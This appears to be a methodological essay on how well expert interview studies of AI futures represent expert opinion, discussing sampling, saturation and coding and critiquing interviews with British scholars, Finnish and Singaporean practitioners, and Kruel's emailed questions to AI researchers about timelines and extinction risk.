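# Expert interview studies of the future of AI, and how far they represent expert opinion

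## What an expert interview study is and what it can claim

In an expert interview study, researchers question people chosen for their special knowledge and analyse their answers. Researchers have used this method to learn what scholars, AI developers and technology commentators expect from artificial intelligence, and why. A study typically draws on a few dozen interviews, while the field of AI has many thousands of researchers.

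Suppose a researcher has interviewed 25 people who build AI systems. Six expect AI to take over most AI research within five years, because coding agents already write most of their programs. The researcher could report that some AI researchers expect this, and why. The researcher could also report that most AI researchers do not expect it, since the other 19 did not.

The statement about "some" is a range claim, which means it is about whether a view or reason exists among experts. One clear interview is enough to support it. The statement about "most" is a prevalence claim, which means it is about what share of experts hold a view. Supporting it requires a good reason to think that the 25 resemble the thousands of experts outside the study. Published wording is often vaguer than either. Readers can easily mistake a share of the 25 for a share of the field when they see a phrase such as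 "experts expect" or "many participants felt".

### From a list of names to a list of themes

A study starts with a target population, the group whose views it is meant to describe. "AI researchers" could mean everyone who published at a large machine learning conference last year, or the technical staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. A researcher who studies only academics will learn little about what engineers at those companies expect.

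The next step is to choose a sampling frame, which is the list that participants are drawn from, such as a conference's authors. The list never matches the population exactly. Conference authors include students who co-wrote one paper and then left the field, but not company staff whose employers keep their work unpublished.

Next, the researcher sends out invitations, the step at which a study usually loses most people. The sociologist Mario Luis Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, describes an invented student, Jane, who wants to interview working-class African Americans about immigration. Jane rings 100 people at random from a telephone directory. Sixty hang up, 40 agree and 35 go through with it, which experienced interviewers would consider lucky. Her response rate, the share of those invited who take part, is 35%. But those 35 were polite and outgoing enough to talk to a stranger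 for two hours, and such people may well think differently about immigrants. This is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who decline differ from those who accept. Jane cannot correct for it, because she knows nothing about the people who hung up. A researcher who has counted the refusals can at most work out bounds, as a later section does for a study of 25 AI researchers.

The interview is usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer follows a list of prepared questions but can ask follow-ups and change the order. Some opinions go missing because some topics never come up and some participants hold back. The political scientist von Soest, in *Why Do We use Expert Interviews?*, recalls that tax officers in two African countries hardly ever spoke directly about corruption. Even seemingly neutral outsiders wanted to know whether donors were paying for the research and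 what other interviewees had said. An AI researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement has similar reasons to be careful.

Someone then transcribes the recording, which removes most of the hesitation and emphasis. Researchers who promised anonymity may also cut details that would identify a speaker, such as an employer's name, even where those details would help a reader judge the opinion.

The researcher then codes the transcripts, labelling passages so that similar statements can be grouped and counted. The codes are grouped into broader themes, and the researcher writes the report around these. A remark that fits no code can be left out at this point, and an unusual view can be absorbed into a broad theme such as "concerns about jobs". The published report contains only a small selection of quotations, which the researcher chose from many hours of interviews.

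### Who counts as an expert

Social scientists have never agreed on who counts as an expert. Much of the debate goes back to a 1991 essay by the German sociologists Michael Meuser and Ulrike Nagel. They define an expert as someone who is responsible for designing, carrying out or controlling the solution to a problem, or who has privileged access to information about groups of people or decisions. They also point out that expertise is partly the researcher's construction, because a person becomes "an expert" when a researcher with a particular question approaches them as one. *Interviewing Experts*, which Bogner, Littig and Menz edited in 2009, gathers much of this discussion in English. Bogner and Menz argue that experts are interesting mainly because their interpretations shape how other people in the field act.

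Von Soest prefers a broad definition, under which anyone who has specialised information about a process, or who took part in it, is an expert on it. A prominent person who knows little about the process does not qualify, and mid-level staff often remember more about how a decision was made than the people who signed it. Von Soest also distinguishes inside experts, who make the decisions, from outside experts, who study them, and advises interviewing both. Insiders have first-hand knowledge but more reason to make themselves look good, while outsiders have a broader view but depend on what others tell them.

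Whether someone counts as an expert therefore depends on the question. An engineer at a frontier AI company is an inside expert on how that company uses AI to write code. The same engineer may know no more than any other well-informed reader about what automation will do to wages. Interviewers in studies of the future of AI often ask the same person both kinds of question.

Interviewers in these studies also ask experts for forecasts, but nobody has inside knowledge of the future. Von Soest lists prediction among the uses of expert interviews but notes that its accuracy, compared with methods based on data, is highly contested. The interviews do document how experts currently reason, which remains useful even if their forecasts turn out wrong.

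### Choosing people on purpose

Few interview studies select participants at random. Most use purposive sampling, in which researchers choose people they judge likely to be informative. Many add snowball sampling, in which earlier participants recommend others.

If a researcher wants to understand an uncommon position, a random draw of 35 people may include only one or two who hold it, or none. Small recommends "sampling for range" in such cases, which means identifying the subgroups that matter and interviewing a set number of people from each. A study of AI might interview ten company researchers, ten academics and ten critics of the companies, whatever their real proportions.

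Referrals help with access. Small guesses that Jane might have interviewed 75 people out of 100 if a friend had vouched for her each time. Her interviewees would then be more likely to know one another, and critics would call the sample biased. Small replies that refusals bias the telephone sample too, and that studies that emphasize their random selection often don't report how many people refused. This is a fair point, but random invitation also keeps the researcher's own acquaintances and preferences from influencing who is invited, an advantage to which Small gives little weight.

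In simulation, purposive selection can require far fewer sources than random selection. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, generated 1,100 artificial populations of 5,000 information sources each, with up to 101 codes spread among the sources, and counted how many sources a researcher must consult to find every code at least once. In the hardest populations, where a code appeared on average in fewer than a tenth of the sources, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. The number fell to about 46 if each new source had to add at least one new code, and to about 20 if the researcher always picked the source that added the most new codes.

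These numbers make purposive selection look somewhat better than it is. The program arrived at 46 by leaving out of the count every source that added nothing new, but a real interviewer often finds out only afterwards that a conversation was repetitive. Reaching 20 requires a researcher who already knows nearly everything about who thinks what. With fewer sources, each code is also repeated less often, so there is less protection against mistaken or untrue statements.

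### Two views of coding

Two people reading the same transcript may label it differently, so some researchers measure how often they agree. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) did this in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, using 60 interviews about sexual behaviour and honesty in research with women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. Two analysts built a codebook that defined each label, or code, with instructions on when to use it and when not to. At regular intervals, two coders labelled the same transcripts and the team compared the results. They discussed every code with poor agreement, revised the codebook and recoded the transcripts where necessary.

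Their final score was a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each apply a code to half of all passages, they will agree about half the time by chance. If they actually agree on 91% of passages, kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.82.

In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke reject agreement between coders as a general test of quality. In their approach, reflexive thematic analysis, the analyst splits, merges or drops codes as their understanding deepens. Meaning comes from the analyst's interpretation and is not already in the transcript to be found. High agreement shows at most that the coders had the same training, and it is easiest to reach with coarse codes that capture only the surface of what people said.

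Whether a study needs a second coder depends largely on what the researcher wants to report. "Fourteen of 25 participants mentioned competition between companies" is a count, and a count is of little use if it changes with the coder, so a second coder is a reasonable check. If the researcher argues that participants all take some unspoken assumption for granted, agreement between coders on labels would hardly test that argument. Readers need long quotations and a clear account of the reasoning to judge it.

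As Guest and colleagues note, a person who does not mention something in an open interview may still believe it or think it important. So even if a count is reliable, 14 mentions among 25 interviewees do not show that the other 11 disagreed.

### The chance of missing a view

How likely is a study to miss a view altogether? Suppose a share p of the population holds it. A person picked at random then fails to hold it with probability 1 − p. If the researcher picks n people independently of one another, the chances multiply, and the probability that all n interviews miss the view is

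(1 − p)ⁿ

For a view that 10% of experts hold, 17 random interviews all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. With 25 interviews the figure is about 7%. Less common views are much easier to miss:

| Share who hold the view | Missed by 12 interviews | Missed by 17 | Missed by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 7% |
| 5% | 54% | 42% | 28% |
| 2% | 78% | 71% | 60% |

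The number of interviews needed for a probability P of hearing a view at least once is n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), where p is the share of experts who hold the view. For a 95% chance of hearing it, a study needs 29 interviews if 10% of experts hold the view and 59 if 5% do.

Interviews can also miss views that participants hold. Van Rijnsoever points out that a code enters the data only if the person has the information and is willing and able to share it, and the researcher notices it. If 10% of experts hold a view, four in five of them would bring it up, and the researcher would recognise it four times in five, then each interview has a 6.4% chance of recording the view, and 17 interviews would miss it about a third of the time.

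Refusals have a similar effect. If the experts who hold a view shared by 10% of the field are half as willing to be interviewed as everyone else, they make up only about 5% of those who accept. The chance that 17 interviews include none of them then rises to about 40%.

With snowball sampling, the formula no longer gives the probability of missing a view, because the chances it multiplies are not independent. People tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect, who often think as they do. If five randomly chosen people each recommend four colleagues who share their opinions exactly, the researcher has 25 transcripts but only five independent chances of meeting the 10% view, and misses it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If no participant would recommend anyone who holds the view, more referrals will not uncover it. A researcher who asks each participant to recommend someone who disagrees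 with them, however, may find a minority view sooner than they would by random sampling.

### Saturation

Most interviewers don't calculate any of this but aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new themes. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss proposed the idea in 1967 for a narrower purpose, building theory from data, but it has since become the usual justification for small samples.

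Guest and colleagues found that their 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. Adding 30 interviews from Nigeria required only five more codes. They concluded that twelve interviews should be enough to understand common perceptions in a fairly uniform group.

Later studies have mostly found similar results. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation. Excluding outliers, tests on real interview data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. One outlier, which looked for broad themes across four countries, needed 20 to 40. Another identified 91% of its codes after nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 before the researchers felt they fully understood them.

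These results apply only partly to AI experts. Most of the tests concerned health, and most of the groups were homogeneous, such as patients with one disease. Guest and colleagues also asked everyone the same questions in the same order, and they warn that twelve interviews will probably not be enough for a varied group or a vague topic. The future of AI is a very broad topic, and the people who study it range from chip designers to philosophers. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) adds that looser interview guides may require larger samples.

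In the study by Guest and colleagues, the first twelve interviews turned up 97% of the codes that proved most frequent across all 60 interviews, but only 82% of the least frequent. Each percentage compares early interviews with later ones from the same study, so a view that none of the 60 women expressed could not count as missing. This is a serious weakness for a snowball sample, where answers may start to repeat because the researcher has exhausted one social circle and not reached others.

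Braun and Clarke go further and call saturation a poor rule for deciding when to stop interviewing. Whether anything "new" turns up depends on how finely the analyst codes, and with broad codes, new ones soon stop appearing. When the themes do little more than restate the interview questions, early saturation is almost guaranteed, because every participant answers the same questions. Braun and Clarke argue that a fresh reading can always find something more, so researchers have to judge when the material is good enough for their purpose. They suspect that many authors choose a number of interviews based on time and money, then mention saturation afterwards to satisfy reviewers. A review of 15 years of interview studies in health journals gives this suspicion some support. According to Hennink and Kaiser, it found that authors who cited saturation never backed it up with procedures from their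 own study.

Hennink and Kaiser distrust formulas like the one above because they assume a random sample and a known prevalence, and interviewers seldom have either. That objection is hard to answer when the formula is used to plan a study, but the formula is still useful afterwards for checking claims of absence. When a researcher reports that nobody in 17 interviews raised some worry, the table shows that a tenth of experts could easily share it, even under the best conditions.

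### What carries over to other people

Every interview study invites the question whether its findings hold beyond the people interviewed, and researchers mean two different things by it.

Statistical generalisation uses a percentage in a sample to estimate the percentage in the population. It requires that each member of the population had a known chance of selection, and enough participants to keep the error small. Small calculates that Jane would need 385 people from a large population, or 278 from a population of 1,000, to estimate a single yes-or-no opinion to within five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence. By the same formula, a perfectly random sample of 25 AI researchers who split evenly would leave an error of about 20 points either way, even if nobody refused to take part.

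Small thinks it is a mistake for qualitative researchers to get as close to this standard as they can, as some methodologists advise. He quotes a well-known textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, which recommends choosing a community for study that is as representative of the country as possible. But interviewing one statistically average American about Turkey joining the European Union would not provide reliable evidence about American opinion, even with another 200 hours of interviews.

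Analytic generalisation, which Small mainly calls logical inference, extends a mechanism or a reason to other cases, but not a percentage. A researcher who sees public drug use in one poor neighbourhood has no grounds to conclude that it is common in poor neighbourhoods generally. But suppose the researcher notices that, after a crime, residents with family roots in the area organise while others retreat indoors, and can trace how those roots lead people to get involved. It is then reasonable to expect that attachment affects how people respond to crime elsewhere, though this hypothesis still needs testing.

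Small would have Jane interview one person, form an idea about why they think as they do, and pick the next person to test that idea, changing her questions as she goes. At the end she could describe how certain experiences lead to certain attitudes, but she could not say that 25% of working-class African Americans favour immigration reform.

Someone interviewing AI researchers might find that those who expect research to be automated quickly tend to see coding as the main obstacle, while those who expect it to be slow point to the time experiments take. If the transcripts show how each belief leads to the forecast, the finding may well help explain disagreements among researchers the interviewer never met. It doesn't show how many researchers are on each side. Small advises Jane to run a survey for that and accept its limitations, including a short, fixed questionnaire that leaves little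 room for reasons.

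## British scholars and Finnish practitioners on imagined AI futures

In the years just before ChatGPT, two academic teams asked experts what a future with AI would look like, without asking when it would arrive. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) asked 25 scholars about the stories people tell about AI. For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, Hautala and Heino (2023) asked 35 people who research, develop or apply AI and robotics about the best and worst futures they could imagine. The first team was British and the second Finnish, but the scholars came from the UK, the rest of Europe, Canada and the US, and 17 of the 35 practitioners worked in Singapore.

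### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Both teams use the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries" from science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 to describe how a nation's shared visions of the future shape its technology, which then affects what the nation imagines next. In 2015, Jasanoff defined an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, that its institutions keep stable and that people act out in public. National AI strategies are one example. Finland's and Singapore's both compare AI to electricity and present it as something a country must adopt or fall behind.

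In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne reviewed 306 articles that use the concept, most often to study energy. They note that the 2015 definition extended it from nations to companies, social movements and professional societies.

An imaginary in this sense belongs to a group, so an interviewer who talks to one person at a time can't observe it directly. Chubb and colleagues dealt with this by asking scholars to describe the visions they saw around them. Hautala and Heino instead redefined an imaginary as one person's interpretation of the shared visions, and allowed it to be undesirable as well as desirable. This definition suits interviews better, but it means their findings concern how 35 individuals make sense of AI, not what Finland or Singapore has collectively settled on.

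### Twenty-five scholars in the summer of 2020

Chubb and colleagues found their participants by reviewing the literature on AI futures and mapping research institutes, centres and universities. Eligible scholars had academic publications that showed expertise in AI and a current post at a university or research organisation. The team also aimed for a balance of gender and race. Sixteen of the 25 participants (64%) did not identify as male, although men dominate some of the disciplines.

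*Speeding up to keep up* (Chubb, Cowling and Reed, 2021), an earlier article from the same interviews, lists the participants' disciplines. Twelve came from social science and related fields such as education, geography and psychology. Eight came from the sciences, including computer science and robotics, and five from the arts and humanities, including music, theatre and film. Most of these experts therefore study how AI affects society and culture, and only a minority come from the fields that build it.

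This breadth is useful for finding a wide range of views, but only among academics. Participants blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies for misleading stories about AI. The eligibility rules excluded journalists, novelists and company engineers without academic posts, so they could not respond to this criticism in the study.

Chubb and colleagues report that nobody refused directly, though several people did not reply. Not replying is also a way to decline, and "several" is too vague to calculate a response rate. With 25 interviewees, the rate would be 83% if five people did not reply and 50% if 25 did not.

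The team held the interviews online because of the pandemic, during a national lockdown that they think may have affected the answers. They emailed participants the questions beforehand. The interviewer first asked about the participant's background, then about the stories commonly told about AI, as the participant thought the public would see them. The next questions were about how far these stories differ from reality, where they come from and who features in them. Participants then defined AI and imagined its role at work, at home, in academic life, in games and in culture. They also described how they felt about the future they had imagined and who should take responsibility for it. The team also asked which stories were missing.

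The researchers coded the interviews deductively, using labels fixed in advance that largely followed the interview questions. They also coded inductively, creating labels as they read to capture ideas the questions did not anticipate. The 2022 article reports the deductive findings, so the division into dominant and missing stories comes from the researchers, not the participants. Its charts count mentions rather than people, so a participant who brings up *The Terminator* four times can add four to the total.

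The quotations are hard to trace to individual participants. Each is labelled with a discipline and a number. Eleven different numbers appear beside "Arts and Humanities", although the 2021 article lists only five participants from those fields. One remark, about the useful work AI does unnoticed in factories, farms and postal processing, appears twice under different disciplines. Readers therefore can't rely on the labels to tell whether computer scientists and literary scholars held different views.

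### Dominant stories and missing ones

The participants thought the public mostly hears about superintelligence, humanoid robots, surveillance, job losses and the power of large technology companies. Chubb and colleagues sort the dominant stories into four types. In the two positive types, AI solves the world's great problems or has almost magical powers, and in the two negative types, it surpasses humans and takes over or threatens a person's livelihood and safety. *The Terminator* was the most common example, followed by HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

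Chubb and colleagues report that almost all participants said superintelligence belonged in fiction. One scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". But elsewhere in the article, they write that the experts disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, and agreed only that the topic distracted from other things. These two accounts don't fit together well, and the article gives no counts to show how much the experts disagreed.

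The missing stories were mostly about everyday life. Chubb and colleagues group them under nine themes, including health, the environment, social justice, household tasks and spirituality. More than half of the participants discussed AI in art and creative work, and almost all mentioned health care. Some said we need boring stories, about supply chains or farm machinery. Others wanted stories about people developers seldom consult. One participant with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, while their partner hated the idea. A survey question about self-driving cars could easily fail to capture why that participant wanted them.

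Chubb and colleagues consider two explanations for why these stories are missing. New technologies may attract extreme stories at first, as the penny-farthing bicycle and electricity did, with ordinary stories following once people get used to them. Or powerful people may benefit from the dominant stories and crowd out the rest, in which case the ordinary ones may never appear without a struggle. Chubb and colleagues suggest combining the two explanations. Their interviews can't show which matters more, because scholars in 2020 would have made the same complaint either way. Comparing news coverage over many years would be a better test.

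### What "unanimously" means

According to Chubb and colleagues, their 25 participants "unanimously" felt that polarised stories were unhelpful. A small minority of the field could still disagree, because even 25 scholars picked at random could easily include nobody from that minority.

The team sought out scholars who publish on the future and social effects of AI rather than sampling at random, and this probably explains much of the agreement. People who have spent years studying what popular images of AI leave out are likely to find those images inadequate.

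The interview questions also encouraged criticism of the dominant stories about AI. Participants had to say which stories dominate, how they differ from reality and which ones are missing, so they had little opportunity to say that the dominant stories are fine. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that participants treated these stories as established and polarised "in part because of the interview schedule".

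It is also unclear what the participants agreed to. The published schedule contains no question about whether polarisation helps or harms. "Unanimously" could mean that all 25 called it unhelpful, or that many did and nobody objected. Few academics would defend a "polarised" debate, because the word itself is critical. The participants might well have disagreed about a more specific question, such as whether newspapers should give more space to warnings about human extinction.

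One interview study gives some idea of what scholars say without this prompting. For *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020) interviewed 18 health researchers in the UK and Canada in 2019. Although the study began with another topic, how the researchers made ethical decisions about their work, 13 of them talked about exaggerated public portrayals of AI, and some were very keen to do so. They described much the same extremes, in which AI is either a miracle or a threat.

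This is better evidence that the complaint is common among researchers, since it came up in conversations about something else. It is also less uniform, because five people did not raise the complaint, though they may have agreed with it. Samuel and colleagues then examined 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles and found sensational reporting there too. Chubb and colleagues did not check real stories in this way. A weakness of Samuel and colleagues' sample is that only ten of the 58 suitable researchers they identified in the UK agreed to an interview.

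Chubb and colleagues anticipate the objection that they spoke only to insiders. They reply that these scholars are well placed to comment because they act as mediators, dealing with both what people think about AI and what it does in particular fields. They add that they studied this community's beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves.

That is a good reason to ask scholars which stories they think are missing, but a weaker reason to trust them on what the public believes, since the people who attend a scholar's lectures or call for a comment are not typical. Chubb and colleagues concede that the interviewees' academic positions may have skewed the answers, and recommend repeating the interviews with the general public.

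They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that the findings indicate that dominant narratives "distract and mislead" public understanding of AI. This is a claim about how stories affect people the team never interviewed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the US and UK, they showed different groups headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

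The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

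Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This fits poorly with the scholars' view that the public thinks of killer robots, though the participants answered four years later and rated risks that the researchers had listed.

Reading five headlines is far less exposure than years of films and news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, notes that the experiments leave open whether such stories influence funding, regulation and institutional agendas. Chubb and colleagues are also concerned about how the stories influence people with power and money. The scholars could be right that stories influence ministers and funders even if they are wrong about newspaper readers.

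### Thirty-five practitioners in Finland and Singapore

Hautala and Heino wanted to hear from people who work with AI, so they interviewed 18 practitioners in Finland and 17 in Singapore, in person, between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The participants included programmers, company founders, managers and university researchers, and seven were robotics students or doctoral candidates. Some had moved from countries such as China, India and Pakistan. Only six of the 35 (17%) were women, which Hautala and Heino attribute to the difficulty of finding female practitioners.

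To find participants, one of the researchers attended AI events and identified important companies and universities in both countries. A companion article, *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices* (Hautala and Ahlqvist, 2022), describes 26 AI practitioners whose jobs and countries match 26 of the 35 exactly, so they are almost certainly the same people. The 14 in Finland came from one meetup group in the city of Turku. The 12 in Singapore had active roles at AI events, for instance as speakers. People who join meetups and give talks about AI are probably more enthusiastic about it than colleagues who do neither. Because of the overlap, the two articles provide one set of interviews on AI and don't independently confirm each other, and the same is true of the two articles by Chubb's team.

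The interviewers asked each practitioner to describe the best and the worst future with AI, and what was likely to happen. Hautala and Heino then used qualitative content analysis, a method that condenses what people say into categories. They first sorted passages under best, worst and most likely. They noticed that many people mixed hope and worry in a single answer, even when the question was only about the best future or only about the worst. To preserve this, they summarised each person's answers in a few sentences, as a line running from best to worst with the likely future somewhere along it. Only then did they compare people and group the lines into three "continuums":

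| Subject | Best future | Worst future | Likely future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines | AI does the routine work and people have time for meaningful lives | AI controls or destroys humans | Closer to the best |
| Society and innovation | People and AI innovate together in a sustainable democracy | Inequality grows, along with fear of depending on technology | In between |
| Economy and power | A sustainable economy in which many share power | Corporations control data and AI development | Closer to the worst |

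The positions in the last column follow the article's abstract and results. Its conclusion swaps the second and third, apparently by mistake.

The practitioners were most hopeful on the subject where they could imagine the worst disaster. Hautala and Heino suggest that people may expect a good future because they can picture such a terrible one. A simpler explanation is that where the likely future falls between the best and worst cases depends on how extreme those cases are. If the worst case is human extinction, almost any future a person expects will be closer to the best case. If the worst case is a few corporations owning most of the data, a practitioner in 2019 could reasonably feel that it had partly happened already. The table therefore does not show that these practitioners considered a takeover by AI less important than corporate power.

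The article also gives no numbers for the three groups, so it doesn't show how many people held each view. The groups also overlap. Hautala and Heino quote one Finnish company founder on autonomous weapons, the continuing need for human expertise and dependence on smartphones, each under a different heading. It is safer to read the continuums as three subjects practitioners discussed than as three kinds of practitioner.

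Hautala and Heino identify what they call decisive questions behind the continuums. The answers would influence which direction the future takes. The questions are whether humans, AI or both together will be in control, how equal a society the technology will create, and how much concentration of power is justified.

The interviews are most informative on the last of these. Practitioners at small companies and universities said that large corporations already had the data needed to develop AI, and many felt powerless to change this. They generally wanted governments to regulate, but some worried that restricting access to data would protect the companies that already owned it. One founder opposed market concentration, then said the best outcome for their own firm would be to be bought by Google or a similar company. A questionnaire would probably have recorded the founder's opposition but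 not the incentive to sell to a large company.

### When the forecasts are out of date

Most of the practitioners believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as intelligent as humans, would come eventually. Their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 15 to 300 years. ChatGPT appeared about four years after the first of these interviews. In 2023, Hautala and Heino concluded that even practitioners had not anticipated how fast AI would progress and spread.

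They offer two reasons. The practitioners worked far from the leading companies and could not see how advanced some systems already were. They also judged progress by comparing machines with humans, which may have been the wrong measure for a technology that learns differently. Both are plausible, but the study can't test them because it didn't interview a second group inside the leading companies at the same time to see whether insiders did any better.

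The practitioners were also less clearly mistaken than they seem, because the main questions were about good, bad and likely futures and gave no dates. A practitioner who didn't mention a chatbot that could write essays by 2022 had not necessarily ruled one out. An estimate of 15 years made in 2019 refers to 2034, so it may still prove too long or too short.

Descriptions of what AI can do go out of date soonest. Chubb and colleagues report that a scientist interviewed in 2020 wished for a tool that would answer a typed question about a chemical with a neat summary of the research. Chatbots now do this routinely. Researchers' own remarks age just as quickly. Hautala and Ahlqvist wrote that "even today, AI remains narrow", meaning limited to specific tasks, in an article published two months before ChatGPT was released.

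Experts' reasons stay useful longer than their forecasts, partly because readers can later check which reasons failed. A doctoral candidate in Singapore argued that computers deal only in numbers, and that numbers cannot capture some parts of creative work. Hautala and Heino observe that by 2023 art made with AI had beaten human work in competitions. Those wins count against using the candidate's argument to predict what machines can produce, though they don't settle whether a machine understands what it makes. If the candidate had given only a date, readers could have learned only that the date was wrong.

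Other statements did not depend on a forecast. One founder in Finland doubted that everyone wants AI to free them from routine work. The founder said some people may like a job with clear boundaries and save their creativity for cooking or building a terrace at home. Faster progress in AI does not refute this and arguably makes the point more urgent. The practitioners' argument about data and corporate power did not depend on a forecast either, and anyone can check it against how the industry has developed since.

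Old interviews also record what people believed before they knew the outcome. A practitioner who tries today to recall what they expected in 2019 will find it hard to set aside what has happened since, and may remember being less surprised than they were. Transcripts from the time avoid this problem, and other researchers can use them to investigate new questions. Chubb and colleagues offer anonymised data on request, and Hautala and Heino planned to open a limited set of transcripts through a data archive. With enough transcripts, someone could examine whether the practitioners who expected AGI within decades reasoned differently from those who expected it to take centuries, which the published article does not do.

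## Written interviews with invited experts and commentators

Some researchers send experts questions by email or web form instead of talking to them. Busy experts can answer when it suits them, and readers see their exact words. But nobody asks a follow-up question when an answer is unclear.

Two programmes have collected written answers about the future of AI from invited people, many of them prominent. Alexander Kruel, a blogger without an academic post, began emailing questions to AI researchers and other academics in 2011. Elon University in North Carolina has asked technology experts about the future of digital life since 2004, and now asks them mostly about AI.

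### Kruel's emails to AI researchers

Kruel wrote for LessWrong, a community blog with a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to find out how academics saw those dangers. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 participants. They include Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; the mathematician Timothy Gowers; and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

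Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing whom to ask, and emailed famous researchers, people found through Wikipedia and web searches, and people LessWrong readers suggested. Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, wrote in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was emailed first and had never replied. *AI Timeline Surveys*, a list by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives response rates of 41% and 65% for two other surveys from 2011 and 2012, but none for Kruel's.

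Kruel posted eleven replies, without names, from people who declined or did not want their answers published. One worked for a company whose policies did not allow taking part. Another felt too poorly informed to comment in public, but might say more in a bar. Several thought the questions had no simple answers.

In the first version, Kruel asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming no global catastrophe. Other questions covered how quickly such a system might improve itself and how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. Several respondents objected that intelligence is not a single scale with a human level on it. Kruel then asked instead about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

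LessWrong readers also complained that some of the wording was loaded. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Kruel replaced a question about making AI "provably friendly" with one about how important it was to research the risks. Kruel later defended the questions as neutral in LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* and pointed out that readers had twice had the chance to refine them. The changes probably improved the questions, but because of them, participants did not all answer the same ones.

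### Why the medians are weak evidence

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports 37 participants, one more than LessWrong's list. Twenty of them each gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, respectively.

These medians combine dates for different events. Nilsson replaced Kruel's question with one about when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI researcher Pei Wang answered 2020, 2030 and 2050, but for AI that works on roughly the same principles as the human mind, whatever its abilities. The dates also varied widely. For an even chance, Richard Loosemore said 2020 and Kevin Korb said 2200.

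Seventeen of the 37 people did not give a full set of dates, and their answers could change the median greatly. If all 37 were ordered by the year in which they saw an even chance of human-level AI, the median would be the 19th person's answer. That would be the second-latest date given if the 17 all expected human-level AI later than the other 20 did, and the second-earliest if they all expected it sooner.

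The first possibility seems more likely, because several of those who gave no dates were clearly sceptical. David Plaisted wrote that human-level intelligence always takes longer than people think. Peter Bentley wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. The medians don't include either opinion, so they probably make the group look more optimistic about progress than it was.

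AGI researchers were also overrepresented. AI Impacts classified 27 participants whose predictions were detailed enough and found that ten were AGI researchers, who made up a tiny part of the field at the time. AGI researchers probably expect AGI sooner than others do, since people seldom devote a career to building something they expect to take centuries. Surveys that invite every author at a large AI conference avoid this imbalance, although some people still decline to take part.

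The answers were not independent either. Each invitation listed people who had already taken part, and Kruel published answers while the series was still running. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, an earlier participant who had called the idea of extinction by AI ludicrous.

### What early experts thought about the danger

The series is more useful as a record of reasons. AI Impacts concluded that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible, but their reasons differed. Bentley thought AI could kill people only if they trusted it to do things it was too stupid to do. Paul Cohen expected humans to ruin the planet through war and ignorance before anyone could build a dangerous machine. William Uther saw AI as a tool without motives of its own, and noted that an off switch is easy to build. Wang thought nobody could prove in advance that an AI would be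 friendly, just as parents cannot prove that a baby will grow up ethical.

Nilsson put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%, but still wanted slightly more money for safety research immediately and far more as AGI approached. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them.

Nilsson's answers are also an example of what a fixed list of questions can miss. He gave a 90% chance that AI, once it could do most human jobs, would become vastly superhuman within five years. One LessWrong reader found this hard to reconcile with his one in 10,000 chance of extinction. Another suggested that a machine built to do jobs might have no reason to harm anyone. An interviewer could have asked Nilsson to explain how the two estimates fit together.

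### Elon University's canvassings

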